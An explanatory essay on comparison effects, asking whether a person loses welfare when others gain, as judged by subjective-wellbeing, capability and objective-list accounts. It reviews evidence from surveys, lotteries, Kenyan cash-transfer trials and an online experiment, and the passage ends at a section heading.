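# When others' gains feel like losses: counting comparison effects under subjective-wellbeing, capability and objective-list accounts of welfare

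## What a comparison effect is, and three accounts of what is good for a person

Alice and Bob are neighbours who each earn 40,000 a year. Bob's income then rises to 60,000 while Alice's stays the same, and she reports being less satisfied with her life than before. Has she lost anything that matters? If so, who should take account of it: Alice, Bob's employer, a government that taxes them both, or a company whose software controls how much of Bob's life she sees?

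Alice's case looks like a comparison effect, a change in a person's reported or actual welfare that comes from a change in what others have while her own possessions stay the same. People disagree about how seriously to take such effects, largely because they disagree about what makes a life go well. Alice's loss may be a real harm, it may be irrelevant to how well her life goes, or she may be worse off only if Bob's gain has taken away something she can do or be.

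### The effect and its limits

Much of the economic interest in comparison began with the Easterlin paradox. Average happiness has stayed flat over long periods while national income per head rose sharply, yet at any one time people with higher incomes tend to report more happiness. Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, argued that the two findings fit together if people judge their incomes against a benchmark. In a simple version, Alice's satisfaction depends on her own income, y, and on the ratio y/y\*, where y\* is the average income of the people she compares herself with. If every income doubles, the ratio stays the same, so her satisfaction rises only through the effect of y. If only Alice's income rises, she gains from both the higher y and the higher ratio.

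The people in y\* are Alice's reference group, and the size of the change in her ratio depends on who they are. If Bob is the only member, his rise takes her ratio from 1 to two-thirds. If he is one of ten neighbours who all earned 40,000, the average rises to 42,000 and her ratio falls only to about 0.95. Researchers often cannot observe the group, so they assume that it consists of people who live nearby. That assumption may be wrong. *Where the streets have no name* (2014), a conference paper on an experiment in the American Life Panel, a US survey panel, reported that people compare their incomes with those of their families much more than the usual focus on neighbours implies. Bob is a neighbour in this example for convenience, and it might be more realistic to make him Alice's brother.

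Comparison with other people also differs from comparison with one's own past, which Clark and colleagues call habituation. Suppose Alice had a pay rise three years ago, enjoyed it for a while and then got used to it. Her satisfaction could fall back even if nothing changed for Bob. That would not be a comparison effect, though a single survey answer might well reflect both habituation and comparison with others.

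A comparison effect also doesn't have to be a loss or involve envy. Alice may simply mind that Bob has more, but his money could also raise what it costs her to live a normal life in the area, let him outbid her for something scarce, or change what she expects for herself. We can't tell from her lower answer which of these is responsible. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016), a discussion paper that uses US survey data on well-being and health, treats others' income as working through several channels at once. As its title indicates, having richer people close by can be a benefit.

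### What "good for a person" means

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral value with the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but whether giving it was good for the donor remains an open question. Similarly, someone can think Alice's reaction petty and still accept that it makes her life worse, or think Bob's rise unfair and deny that it has harmed her.

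Welfare can also refer to a stretch of time or to a whole life. An unhappy month after Bob's news might lower Alice's welfare for that month but hardly affect it over eighty years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a theory of well-being also has no direct moral implications. Even if Alice is worse off, it doesn't follow that anyone owes her a remedy, so we need a separate argument about who should take account of her loss.

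Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare by the role they give to a person's attitudes. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, on a subjective theory something is good for you only if you have a favourable attitude towards it, or would have one under ideal conditions. On an objective theory, something can be good for you without any such attitude. The three verdicts on Alice come from the subjective-wellbeing, capability and objective-list accounts of welfare. Desire-based accounts belong with subjective wellbeing, since they too make a person's own attitudes decisive.

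### Subjective accounts: feelings, life satisfaction and desires

Subjective wellbeing covers how people feel from moment to moment and how satisfied they are with their lives. These are different things, and statisticians keep them apart. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), written to guide national statistics offices, distinguishes life evaluation, a reflective assessment of one's life or some part of it, from affect, a person's feelings at a particular time. (It adds a third component, eudaimonia, roughly the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things.)

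Researchers use different questions to measure life evaluation and feelings. Angner (2009), in *The Politics of Happiness*, describes several of the best-known instruments. To measure life evaluation, researchers use the "ladder of life", on which people rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. To measure feelings, they use the U-index, the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. They take an episode-by-episode record of someone's day and count an episode as unpleasant if the strongest feeling in it was negative.

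Suppose Alice is awake for sixteen hours a day and two of them are unpleasant, which gives a U-index of 0.125. After Bob's rise she may still have two bad hours a day, since she rarely thinks about him, yet place herself lower on the ladder when an interviewer asks her to rate her life as a whole. Or she might wince each morning at the sight of his new car and still judge her life to be as good as before. In the original case, we know only that her life satisfaction fell, not whether her days became more unpleasant.

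Some instruments even include a comparison in their wording. On one of the four items of the Subjective Happiness Scale, which Angner reproduces, people rate themselves as less happy or more happy "compared to most of my peers". If Alice's peers became happier and she felt the same as before, her honest rating on that item would fall.

A government can collect such answers without believing that welfare consists in them. By 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, but the OECD treats subjective wellbeing as only one component of well-being, alongside income, health, knowledge and skills, safety and social connections. A subjective-wellbeing account of welfare is the stronger claim that Alice's welfare consists in how she feels or how she judges her life. Angner finds this assumption behind much of the research that uses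 subjective measures. The oldest related view in philosophy is hedonism, on which well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

The first answer on this account is that Alice has suffered a real harm, and that the harm is no smaller because someone else's good fortune caused it.

Desire-based accounts, the other main branch of subjective accounts, hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Much of their present standing comes from economics. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could hope to infer from choices.

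Angner warns against confusing getting what one wants with feeling satisfied. A desire is fulfilled when the thing desired comes about, whatever the person then feels or knows. If Alice wants to earn at least as much as the people around her, a desire account therefore counts Bob's pay rise as a loss to her from the day it takes effect, even if she never hears of it and so feels no distress. If all she wants is a paid-off house and time for her garden, his rise frustrates neither desire, and any unhappiness it causes her matters only so far as she wants not to be unhappy.

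The first answer is that Alice suffers a real harm if Bob's gain frustrates something she wants. Desire theorists have proposed different accounts of which wants count, including a person's present desires, her desires about the overall shape of her life, and the desires she would have if she were fully informed. These could easily differ for Alice, who might on reflection not care at all about her neighbour's salary. A further question, which belongs with the discussion of envy, is whether wants about what other people get should count in the same way as wants about one's own life.

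### Capability: what a person can do and be

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered the capability approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum did much to develop it. Its basic distinction is between functionings and capabilities. Functionings are what a person manages to do or be. Examples in *Functionings and capabilities* (2014), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, include being well-nourished, working, caring for a child and taking part in social events. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it.

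The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the difference with a woman who has the legal right to vote but no transport to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. Another person, who could easily get to a polling station but chooses to stay at home, has the capability without the functioning. The two would seem alike if one looked only at who had voted.

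Capability theorists treat money as a means. How much a person can do with a given sum depends on what they call conversion factors, which include her body, her society and her physical surroundings. Sen's standard example is a disabled person who has the same resources as an able-bodied person but can do less with them. She must spend a good part of them on a wheelchair to move about, and she can then go only where a wheelchair can go.

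Bob's income might matter to Alice in this way, by changing the surroundings in which she spends her 40,000. If Bob and enough others buy cars and the bus company cuts its service, she can reach fewer places on the same income. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that Sen often cites Adam Smith's analysis of relative poverty, so the idea that poverty depends partly on what others have is an old one in this tradition. The first answer on a capability account is that Alice is worse off if she can no longer do or be something valuable that she could before.

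The capability approach is more a framework than a finished theory. It focuses on what people can do and be, but leaves much of the choice of which capabilities matter to the theories that people build on it. Two capability theorists could therefore look at the same facts about Alice and disagree.

### Objective lists

On an objective-list account, certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are typical entries. Some defenders give a single reason why all the entries belong on the list, for example that each perfects human nature. Others think there may be nothing more to say than that each makes a life better in its own way.

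After Bob's income rises, Alice has the same knowledge, friends and achievements as before. So the first answer is that his income is irrelevant to her welfare unless it affects something on the list. It might, if they are friends and the income gap weakens their friendship. In that case she loses friendship, and the gap is only a contributing cause.

Whether Alice's unhappiness counts on an objective-list account depends on what the list contains. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives pleasure, knowledge and deep relationships as examples. If pleasure is on the list, her unhappiness counts as one loss among others that she might have suffered.

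The other first answers will also need correction. A subjective-wellbeing account gives no single answer when Alice's ladder score and the record of her days conflict. A capability theorist has to decide whether living without a sense of inferiority counts as one of the things a person can be. If it does, the conditional answer moves much closer to "real harm". The accounts may end up closer together or further apart than they started, depending on how Bob's gain came to affect Alice.

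### Why an AI system cannot avoid an answer

Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant whether to take a better-paid job among much richer colleagues. A recommender system, the software that selects and orders what a user sees, determines whether and where Bob's photographs of his new kitchen appear in her feed. A ministry uses a model to compare two tax plans. In each case the system's output depends on some view of what is good for people, even if nobody wrote that view down. Gabriel and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google, observe that any metric of well-being assumes something about what well-being is, and they ask developers to be open about their assumptions. Leaving comparison out of the model is one such assumption. A model that counts only each person's own income will record Bob's rise as 20,000 for Bob and zero for Alice, which implies that she has lost nothing. If the ministry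 uses life-satisfaction scores instead, as some governments already do to supplement cost-benefit analysis, Alice's lower score counts as a loss in the total, whether or not anyone at the ministry decided that it should.

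## Finding how another person's gain causes a loss

Alice's survey answer shows that she is less satisfied since Bob's rise, but not how his extra 20,000 affected her. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, argued that one person's actions can affect another's constraints (what she can choose), expectations (what she thinks will follow) or preferences (how she ranks her options). It helps to split Alice's constraints in two, giving four routes in all, because Bob's gain might raise the price of something she can still buy or use up something that only a few people can have.

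### Four routes and two tests

In an example of felt comparison, Bob buys a boat and keeps it in his drive. Alice has never wanted to sail, and nobody treats her any differently because of the boat, but she sees it every morning and minds.

Now suppose that everyone on the street gets a smartphone, and the local clinic stops answering its telephone and takes bookings only online. Alice was happy with her landline, but she now needs a smartphone to see a doctor. This is a participation cost. If the phone and contract come to 540 in the first year, she pays a little over 1% of her income, while a neighbour on 12,000 would pay 4.5%. Bob's own purchase made almost no difference, because the clinic changed its system only when nearly all its patients had phones. (Sen's argument about shame and participation, which belongs with the capability account, concerns costs of this sort.)

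The third case is competition for places. Bob pays for tutoring, and his child wins the university place that Alice's child would have had. The loss falls first on Alice's child, and on Alice through her child.

Finally, suppose that Alice and Bob work for the same firm. Bob's pay rise might mean that the firm is increasing everyone's pay and Alice's will follow, or that it has passed her over. She can feel better or worse depending on what she infers about her own prospects.

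Two questions help to distinguish the ways Bob's gain could cause Alice's loss. Would the loss remain if Alice never learned of the gain? Would it remain if she knew about the gain but did not mind Bob having more?

| Route | Alice and Bob | Would the loss remain if she never learned of the gain? | Would it remain if she did not mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt comparison | Bob buys a boat | No | No |
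| Participation cost | The clinic takes bookings only online | Yes | Yes |
| Competition for places | Bob's tutored child wins the place | Yes | Yes |
| News about one's prospects | Bob's rise shows Alice that the firm has passed her over | No, though the firm has still passed her over | Yes |

When Bob's salary troubles Alice only as evidence about her own prospects, the answer to the second question is yes, because she can wish him well and still worry about her career.

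The tests give the same results for participation costs and competition for places. To tell them apart, we can ask whether Alice could get back what she lost without anyone else giving it up. The clinic can start answering its telephone again without Bob giving up his smartphone, but a university with 100 places can't admit Alice's child without turning someone else away.

The tests are for finding what made Alice feel worse or rate her life lower, so they leave out the unfelt losses that a desire-based account would also count.

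People can also easily mistake a practical concern about relative position for felt comparison. If interviewers judge candidates' suits against one another, Alice needs a better suit once the other candidates have bought better ones, even if she has no interest in clothes. She cares about her relative position because the interviewers act on it.

### Why everyone's effort can cancel out

The race for university places is an example of a problem the economist Fred Hirsch described in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch never neatly defined his main term, "positional goods". Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs it as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without lowering their quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Masters, suburban land, leadership jobs and "undiscovered" tourist destinations.

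His argument begins with economic growth. Better technology lets the same number of workers make more food and clothes, so as a country gets richer, most people come to have enough of both. They then start to want things only a few people had before, such as a house at the edge of the countryside or a senior job, but growth can't supply many more of these. Who gets them depends on how people rank in something else, usually money or qualifications. If three attractive jobs are open, the three best-qualified applicants get them, however well qualified the fourth applicant is.

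Hirsch described what happens when too many people want such a good. If nothing limits access, the good gets crowded, as when families move to a suburb to be near the fields and a developer then builds another suburb between them and the fields. If property rights or zoning rules limit access, the good, such as leisure land, goes to the highest bidders. When the good is a job, employers screen applicants harder, and people need longer and more expensive educations to get work that once required less schooling.

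Suppose that 200 children apply for the university's 100 places and the highest exam scores win. Tutoring costs 2,000 and adds ten marks. If only Bob buys it, his child may overtake Alice's and take the hundredth place. Alice can then buy it too, and so can everyone else. Once all 200 families have paid, a total of 400,000, every score is ten marks higher and the same 100 children get in as would have without tutoring, so the money is wasted. Yet each family had a good reason to pay, since its child would otherwise have been ten marks behind. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, compared the situation to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone is on tiptoe.

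This calculation assumes that tutoring only moves children up the ranking. If they also learn chemistry that they later use, part of the 400,000 was spent on something useful.

Hirsch discussed both status goods, whose appeal he explained by envy, emulation and pride, and goods that people want for their own sake, such as a stretch of shore that gives access to the sea. The Harvard Crimson's reviewer took him to be writing mainly about status, as with a Paris dress that loses its worth when everyone has one. Tyssedal stresses that fixed supply is enough to start a wasteful race for goods like the shore, even among people who don't care about status. Econlib's *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality* makes a similar point about housing. Living near centres of commerce and finance has practical benefits, so the best locations become more expensive even for a buyer who doesn't care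 about their prestige. Alice can therefore lose out to Bob without envying him. Whether rank is good in itself is a separate question, which bears on objective lists.

Most philosophers now instead follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who call a good "positional" if its value to its owner depends on her place in the distribution of that good. In this sense the tutoring is the positional good, because it helps each child less the more of it the others have. Tyssedal argues that Hirsch's meaning identifies the more basic fact. That seems right in Alice's case, since families buy tutoring to get ahead because there are only 100 places.

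How much of the economy works this way is open to dispute. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, attributed to Hirsch the claim that growth is only inflation in the price of scarce positional goods, and called that claim fallacious. Tyssedal reads Hirsch as claiming less, since Hirsch accepted that growth had met many people's basic needs. I think Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, raises the more useful objection for Alice's case.

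Before attributing a loss to competition for places, we need to check that the places are limited. There can only be 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but the total number of companies isn't fixed, and employers in many skilled professions are constantly looking for more people. So Alice may be wrong to think that she missed a promotion because Bob got one. Similarly, if a university with 100 places can add another, Bob's child and Alice's can both go.

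### When another's gain is good news, and for how long

Bob's gain can also cheer Alice up. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, asked why people in fast-developing countries often tolerate sharply rising inequality. They began with a traffic jam in a tunnel whose two lanes run in the same direction. A driver stuck in the left lane feels much better when the right lane starts to move, because he expects his own turn to come soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, he starts to suspect foul play, and eventually he may be furious enough to cross the double line. They call the initial good feeling the tunnel effect. It can turn to anger simply because time passes.

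The paper's mathematical appendix separates envy from prospects. Let y be Alice's income, b Bob's income and e the income she expects in future, so that her welfare is U = V(y, b, e). The effect on her of a small rise in Bob's income is then

∂U/∂b = V₂ + V₃ · ∂e/∂b

V₂ is the direct effect of Bob's income on her, which is negative if she envies him and positive if she is pleased for him. V₃ is the value to her now of an extra unit of expected income, and ∂e/∂b is how much her expected income changes when his income changes.

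Suppose that each extra 1,000 for Bob lowers Alice's welfare by 2 points through envy but also leads her to expect 500 more for herself, and that each 1,000 she expects adds 6 points. She gains 3 points and loses 2, so she is better off by 1. Five years later she has had no rise, and another 1,000 for Bob makes her expect only 100 more. She now gains 0.6 points and loses 2, so she is worse off by 1.4, though she is no more envious than before.

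The appendix also describes someone whose hope fades steadily while the other person's income keeps growing. If he feels no envy or goodwill, he ends up exactly as well off as he started. Lost hope alone therefore doesn't explain the driver's fury, which also seems to depend on his suspicion of foul play.

Whether people feel hopeful in the first place depends on how they explain others' success. They can hope to be lucky next if they put it down to luck, but not if they put it down to favouritism. Where one ethnic or religious group makes most of the gains, the others may resent it from the start. People who believe the total amount of wealth is fixed may even expect to lose what they have. Hirschman and Rothschild suggest this could explain some of the envy anthropologists reported in peasant villages. A villager may be unhappy about his neighbour's advance because he thinks he will soon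 be poorer himself.

Their evidence came mostly from other observers' reports. In a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, nearly half the respondents said their situation had got worse over the previous five years. Most nevertheless said industrial growth had benefited people like them, and pointed to the jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found.

The economist Claudia Senik later tested the idea with household surveys. *When information dominates comparison* (2004) used data on 4,685 Russians from 1994 to 2000 and found that they were more satisfied when their reference group earned more. *Ambition and Jealousy* (2005) used over a million observations from Europe and the United States. For this study, Senik estimated what each person would typically earn given characteristics such as sex, education, experience and occupation, and treated this as the income of the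 person's professional peers. She then tested whether satisfaction rose or fell with peer income, controlling for the gap between peer income and the person's actual income.

Satisfaction fell as peers' income rose in the stable economies of Western Europe, but it increased with peers' income in Russia, Hungary, the Baltic states and the United States. In Poland, the coefficient on peers' income went from −0.263 in 1987–89, under socialism, to +2.933 in 1994–96, after the abrupt move to a market economy in 1990. These coefficients come from a model of the odds of being satisfied, so they are not points on a satisfaction scale. In the post-communist countries, the positive effect was stronger among people under 41 and people with volatile incomes. This fits the tunnel effect, since both groups have more use for information about the future.

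A positive coefficient shows only that hope outweighed envy, so Polish workers in 1995 may well have felt both. Senik also assumes that education and occupation affect satisfaction only through the income typical of them. If better-paid occupations also offer more interesting work, or more security when other people are losing their jobs, some of the positive effect is not due to hope. The reversal in Poland is harder to explain this way, though security may also have mattered more there after 1990.

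The choice of reference group also matters. The Americans in Senik's study were happier when people in their own line of work earned more, whereas other US studies she cites, which used neighbours' earnings or state incomes, tended to find the opposite. Clark and Senik suggest that colleagues' incomes contain more information about a person's own prospects than other groups' incomes do. Bob's pay rise may therefore give Alice hope if he is a colleague, but she may learn little about her own prospects from it if he is a neighbour in a different trade.

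China may be a recent example of hope running out. In earlier surveys there, large majorities said their families were better off than five years before. Ren Mu, who teaches international affairs at Texas A&M, told Feng (2024), in *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows*, that people who believed they could advance didn't really care about inequality. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese lose confidence in meritocracy as path to greater wealth* (2024), the share of people who agreed that effort is always rewarded fell from 62% in 2004 to 28% in 2023. *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, which compares the surveys, found that respondents in 2023 were more likely than earlier ones to attribute poverty and wealth to structural factors such as unequal opportunities.

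Some of the change may come from the survey method. Researchers ran the 2004 survey in person and the 2023 surveys online through the finance app Alipay, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese now more likely blame being poor inequality unfair system study shows*. The pandemic also came between 2004 and 2023. Hirschman and Rothschild expected hope to run out even without a downturn, and the Chinese figures can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of bad news.

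### One event, several routes

A single event can easily work by all four routes. Suppose half of Alice's street, including Bob, gets a large pay rise, and her life satisfaction falls by one point on the ten-point ladder. Suppose also that the effects add up. She loses 0.3 because she minds about the boat, 0.2 because the clinic moved online and 0.7 because her child lost a university place, and she gains 0.2 from the hope that her own pay will follow. She would still be down by 0.9 if she had never learned of the pay rises, and by 0.7 if she had known but not minded.

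If a well-meaning friend blames envy for Alice's whole one-point loss and persuades her to stop paying attention to her neighbours, Alice gets back the 0.3 that envy caused but loses the 0.2 she gained from hope. She is only 0.1 better off, and her child still has no university place. She is also less likely to hear about the tutoring before her second child applies. Someone who also thinks that envy shouldn't count at all would make a bigger mistake by dismissing the whole loss, when envy caused only 0.3 of it.

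Two routes can also have opposite effects that cancel out. If Alice lost 0.3 through envy and gained 0.3 through hope, and nothing else changed, her survey answer would stay the same and a researcher would find no comparison effect.

Researchers can make the same mistake as the friend when they interpret the ratio of a person's income to her reference group's income. If satisfaction falls as the group's income rises, that alone doesn't show that people mind being behind. Clark and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that others' income might matter for other reasons, such as higher prices, and they set those reasons aside. That is reasonable in a model of social comparison, but higher prices can still affect the satisfaction people report in surveys.

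Manski warned that many processes can produce the same observed outcomes. He recommended controlled experiments and careful questions about how people perceive their interactions with others. The first test suits an experiment, since a researcher can tell some people what their peers earn and not tell others. The second is harder because a researcher can't remove Alice's resentment to see what loss remains, but can ask her what would put things right. If she says she wants a university place for her child, getting rid of Bob's boat would not meet that need.

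## Measuring how much people lose when others gain

To estimate a loss like Alice's, economists usually start with a large survey. They estimate how people's answers to a wellbeing question vary with their own income and with the average income of a group they might compare themselves with. The result is an average over many people, and it usually combines all the ways others' income might affect their answers.

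### The standard regression

Clark and colleagues give the usual equation as

W = b₁ · ln(y) + b₂ · ln(y/y\*) + controls

W is the person's wellbeing score, y is her income and y\* is the average income of her reference group. The controls are other things that could affect her score, such as age and working hours. Because the equation uses logarithms, equal percentage changes have equal effects, so a rise from 20,000 to 30,000 has the same effect as one from 40,000 to 60,000. The coefficient b₁ measures the effect of income when her position relative to the group stays the same, and b₂ measures the effect of that position.

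Suppose that b₁ is 0.2 and b₂ is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, that Alice and Bob both start at 40,000, and that Bob is Alice's whole reference group.

| What happens | Change from own income | Change from comparison | Total change for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Bob's income rises by 50% | 0 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Only Alice's income rises by 50% | +0.08 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| Both incomes rise by 50% | +0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |

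If Bob's income rises to 60,000, Alice would need about 52,400 to report the same score as before. If both incomes rise by the same proportion, g, her score rises by b₁ · ln(1 + g). So if b₁ were zero, raising everyone's income by the same proportion would not change anyone's score.

Researchers often estimate the same equation in a rearranged form:

W = (b₁ + b₂) · ln(y) − b₂ · ln(y\*) + controls

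This gives one coefficient on a person's own income and another on others' income, and the two add up to b₁. With the numbers above, they are 0.6 and −0.4. If a study finds that others' income hurts as much as a person's own income helps, that implies b₁ is zero.

### Growth and the Easterlin paradox

In the equation, the Easterlin paradox is a difference between two slopes. The slope between income and happiness is b₁ + b₂ within a country at any one time, but only b₁ when the whole country gets richer.

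Real income per person in the United States almost doubled between 1973 and 2004, while average happiness showed essentially no trend. Of the five European countries that Clark and colleagues plot, only Italy had a clear rise in life satisfaction, from 2.67 to 2.88 on a four-point scale. In East Germany, however, real incomes rose substantially in the decade after reunification, and life satisfaction rose too.

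A flat line is weaker evidence for b₁ = 0 than it looks. If b₁ were 0.2, a doubling of everyone's income over about thirty years would raise the average score by only 0.14 on a ten-point scale. Changes in health, family life or trust could easily hide a rise that small. Clark and colleagues also consider a version in which the benefit of general growth shrinks towards zero as a country gets richer, which would fit both the American and the East German data.

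Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) found that, for some measures, wellbeing rises with income about as steeply between countries as within them. Under the simple equation, comparison effects would make the slope steeper within countries, so their finding suggests that b₂ is close to zero. Easterlin (2016) replied that his paradox concerns long-run trends, and that researchers who find a link between growth and happiness are often measuring the effects of booms and recessions.

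Comparing the slope between countries with the slope within them can't settle the matter either. Clark and colleagues extend their equation so that people also compare their country with others, with a coefficient b₃. The slope between countries is then b₁ + b₃ and the slope within them is b₁ + b₂, so the two can be equal even if people care a great deal about how their income compares with their neighbours'. A better way to estimate b₂ is to look at individuals whose neighbours got richer.

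### Richer neighbours in surveys and lotteries

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) measured this effect in the United States. It used a national survey that interviewed the same people in 1987–88 and 1992–94, and matched their answers to average earnings in their local areas, which had about 150,000 inhabitants each. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more reported less happiness. *Relative Income and Happiness* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and colleagues, 2018) describes the link between happiness and others' income as at least as strong as the link between happiness and a person's own income. On that estimate, b₁ is zero or below, and Americans would gain no happiness from growth they all shared.

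Discontented people might be more likely to live in rich areas, which could explain the result. Luttmer had two interviews with each person, so he could check this explanation, and he concluded that it did not account for the result. He thought the most likely cause was that people care about their relative consumption.

Prices are a harder problem, since Alice's rent may go up when everyone else in her area gets richer. Ifcher and colleagues report that in other work, with additional controls, the cost of living explained the negative link between others' income and wellbeing. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* separates four channels: public goods, the cost of living, expectations of future income, and direct effects such as envy or altruism. It uses Gallup data to compare incomes in a person's ZIP code with incomes in her metropolitan area. Rich people in her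 ZIP code may help pay for a good park, whereas those across the metropolitan area can push up her rent without improving her street.

Lotteries avoid some of these problems because they make some people richer at random. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode and gives cash and a BMW to ticket holders who live there. Kuhn and colleagues (2011) compared winners' neighbours with people elsewhere. Neighbours who hadn't bought a ticket had more cars than similar people elsewhere, but, according to Ifcher and colleagues, their wellbeing was not lower. The result is notable because these neighbours also had reason to regret not buying a ticket, which should have made them feel even worse.

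The Moving to Opportunity experiment in the United States used a lottery to offer poor families help with moving to less poor neighbourhoods. Researchers again found no harm from having richer neighbours, and Ifcher and colleagues list the study among those with a positive effect. But the families who moved also got safer streets, so the experiment shows that the combined effects of moving were good for them and provides little evidence about b₂ alone.

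These lotteries give a reason to doubt that the effect is as large as Luttmer's estimate, at least among neighbours, but they don't rule out a small one. If a neighbour's gain lowered wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, a study would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if neighbours tend to resemble one another.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

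Between 2011 and 2013, researchers studied cash transfers from the charity GiveDirectly in villages in western Kenya. The sums were very large by local standards, and a lottery decided which of the poor households received them. In the 2019 version of a paper by Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro, the psychological wellbeing of recipients' neighbours fell by about half as much as recipients' wellbeing rose. If each recipient had two such neighbours, their losses would roughly cancel the recipient's gain.

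The first version was dated 28 October 2015. The World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing* reports that The Economist covered it the next day, and that its authors quickly revised it to mention an earlier randomised trial with similar findings.

However, the loss appeared only in life satisfaction, not in the other measures of how people felt. In the same trial, Haushofer, Shapiro and Thomas reported no average harm to the wellbeing of people who received nothing. The two findings are compatible if neighbours judged their lives less favourably but were no more stressed or depressed from day to day.

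A later and much larger trial had more encouraging results. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-time transfers of about 1,000 US dollars to over 10,500 poor households in 653 Kenyan villages. The transfers equalled more than 15% of the local economy. Recipients spent much of the money nearby, and each dollar transferred raised local output by an estimated 2.5 dollars. Prices hardly rose. Households that had received nothing consumed more, apparently without working more, and the researchers found no harm to them in areas of life outside the market.

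Wiebe (2024), in *Reanalysis of Egger et al. (2022)*, found no coding errors or conceptual problems and trusted the main results. He also pointed out that the transfers went to households with thatched roofs, but most of the indirect benefit went to households with metal roofs, which were ineligible and probably wealthier.

The neighbours in the two trials were different. In the earlier one, a poor family could watch an equally poor family next door win the lottery. In the later one, many non-recipients started out better off than the recipients, and they sold things to the recipients once those families had money to spend. If a shopkeeper lost a little through envy and gained more through extra sales, the trial would record a net gain.

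*Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs* (Baseler, Gazeaud and Snowberg, 2026), a synthesis of evidence from experiments with cash and in-kind transfers, supports this reconciliation. On average, non-recipients' consumption and assets hardly changed. In the longer term, psychological harm appeared among households that had lost a lottery within their own village, mostly those with low consumption. It didn't appear where an eligibility rule decided who got the transfer.

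The difference in harm between eligibility rules and lotteries could be due to poverty as much as to people accepting a rule more easily, because eligibility rules usually leave out the better-off and the harm falls mostly on poor households. The earlier Kenyan trial also doesn't fit the pattern perfectly. Baseler and colleagues find that the harm emerges in the longer term, whereas neighbours' life satisfaction in Kenya had already fallen within the trial's two or three years.

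*Does money buy happiness?*, a study of cash transfers in Zambia, found that recipients' happiness depended more on how poor they considered themselves relative to other households in the community than on how much they consumed. If that is right, part of a recipient's gain comes from moving past her neighbours, and giving everyone the same transfer would produce less happiness per household than a trial suggests. But the causation might run the other way, since happier people may see their relative position more favourably.

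These trials are still a small basis for generalising. Miguel (2025), in *Spillovers and General Equilibrium Effects of Social Protection Programs*, says little evidence exists on how such programmes affect people who don't receive them directly, partly because the studies are so hard to run. The Kenyan evidence and the 2026 synthesis support at most a conditional estimate. A neighbour's windfall can lower the life satisfaction of poor people who missed out in a local lottery, but it seems to do little harm, or even some good, to others.

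### Two points or ten

Even in a village trial, a neighbour's money changes many things at once. Ifcher and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of comparison in an online experiment in December 2017. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of the 996 people who completed the experiment, the researchers excluded 136 who had failed at least one attention check, leaving 860.

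Each participant answered four questions about her current mood, which gave a score from 4 to 20. She then learned that she and an anonymous partner had each randomly received either two or ten points. A point was worth one dollar for half of the participants, and the others got six dollars regardless of points. Immediately afterwards, each participant answered the mood questions again.

The researchers measured the effect of being poorer by comparing two groups of people who each had two points. In one group the partner had ten points, and in the other the partner also had two. Both groups had the same reward and the same reason to be disappointed with it, so a difference in mood could come only from what the partner got. The version with worthless points tested whether people minded the partner's money or only the partner's higher score.

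People felt worse when their partner had more. They felt about equally bad whether the points were worth money or nothing, even though they cared a lot about their own money. Receiving ten dollars rather than two raised mood by 2.17 points more than receiving ten worthless points rather than two did. There was no sign that people enjoyed being ahead, as the estimated effects of having more than the partner were all negative.

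This last result is a problem for the standard regression, which implies that when Bob's income rises, his gain from relative position equals Alice's loss if they compare only with each other. If people dislike being behind but get nothing from being ahead, Alice loses from the comparison and Bob gains nothing from it, so it makes the two of them worse off in total.

The results also varied by politics and gender. Having fewer dollars than the partner lowered mood by 2.26 points among conservatives and 0.11 among progressives, and by 1.75 points among women and 0.29 among men. These differences are only suggestive, because neither met the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.056 for politics and 0.104 for gender), and comparing several subgroups often turns up some differences by chance.

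The experiment shows that a comparison can hurt by itself, without any effect on rent or university places and without any news about anyone's career. It is less clear how far this result applies to Alice. Participants reported their mood within minutes of learning that a stranger had won eight dollars, whereas Alice will live near Bob for years. She may get used to his income, or the gap may bother her more each time he invites her to dinner.

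### Whose income to use

In the experiment every participant had a reference group of one. Survey researchers usually have to guess who is in the group.

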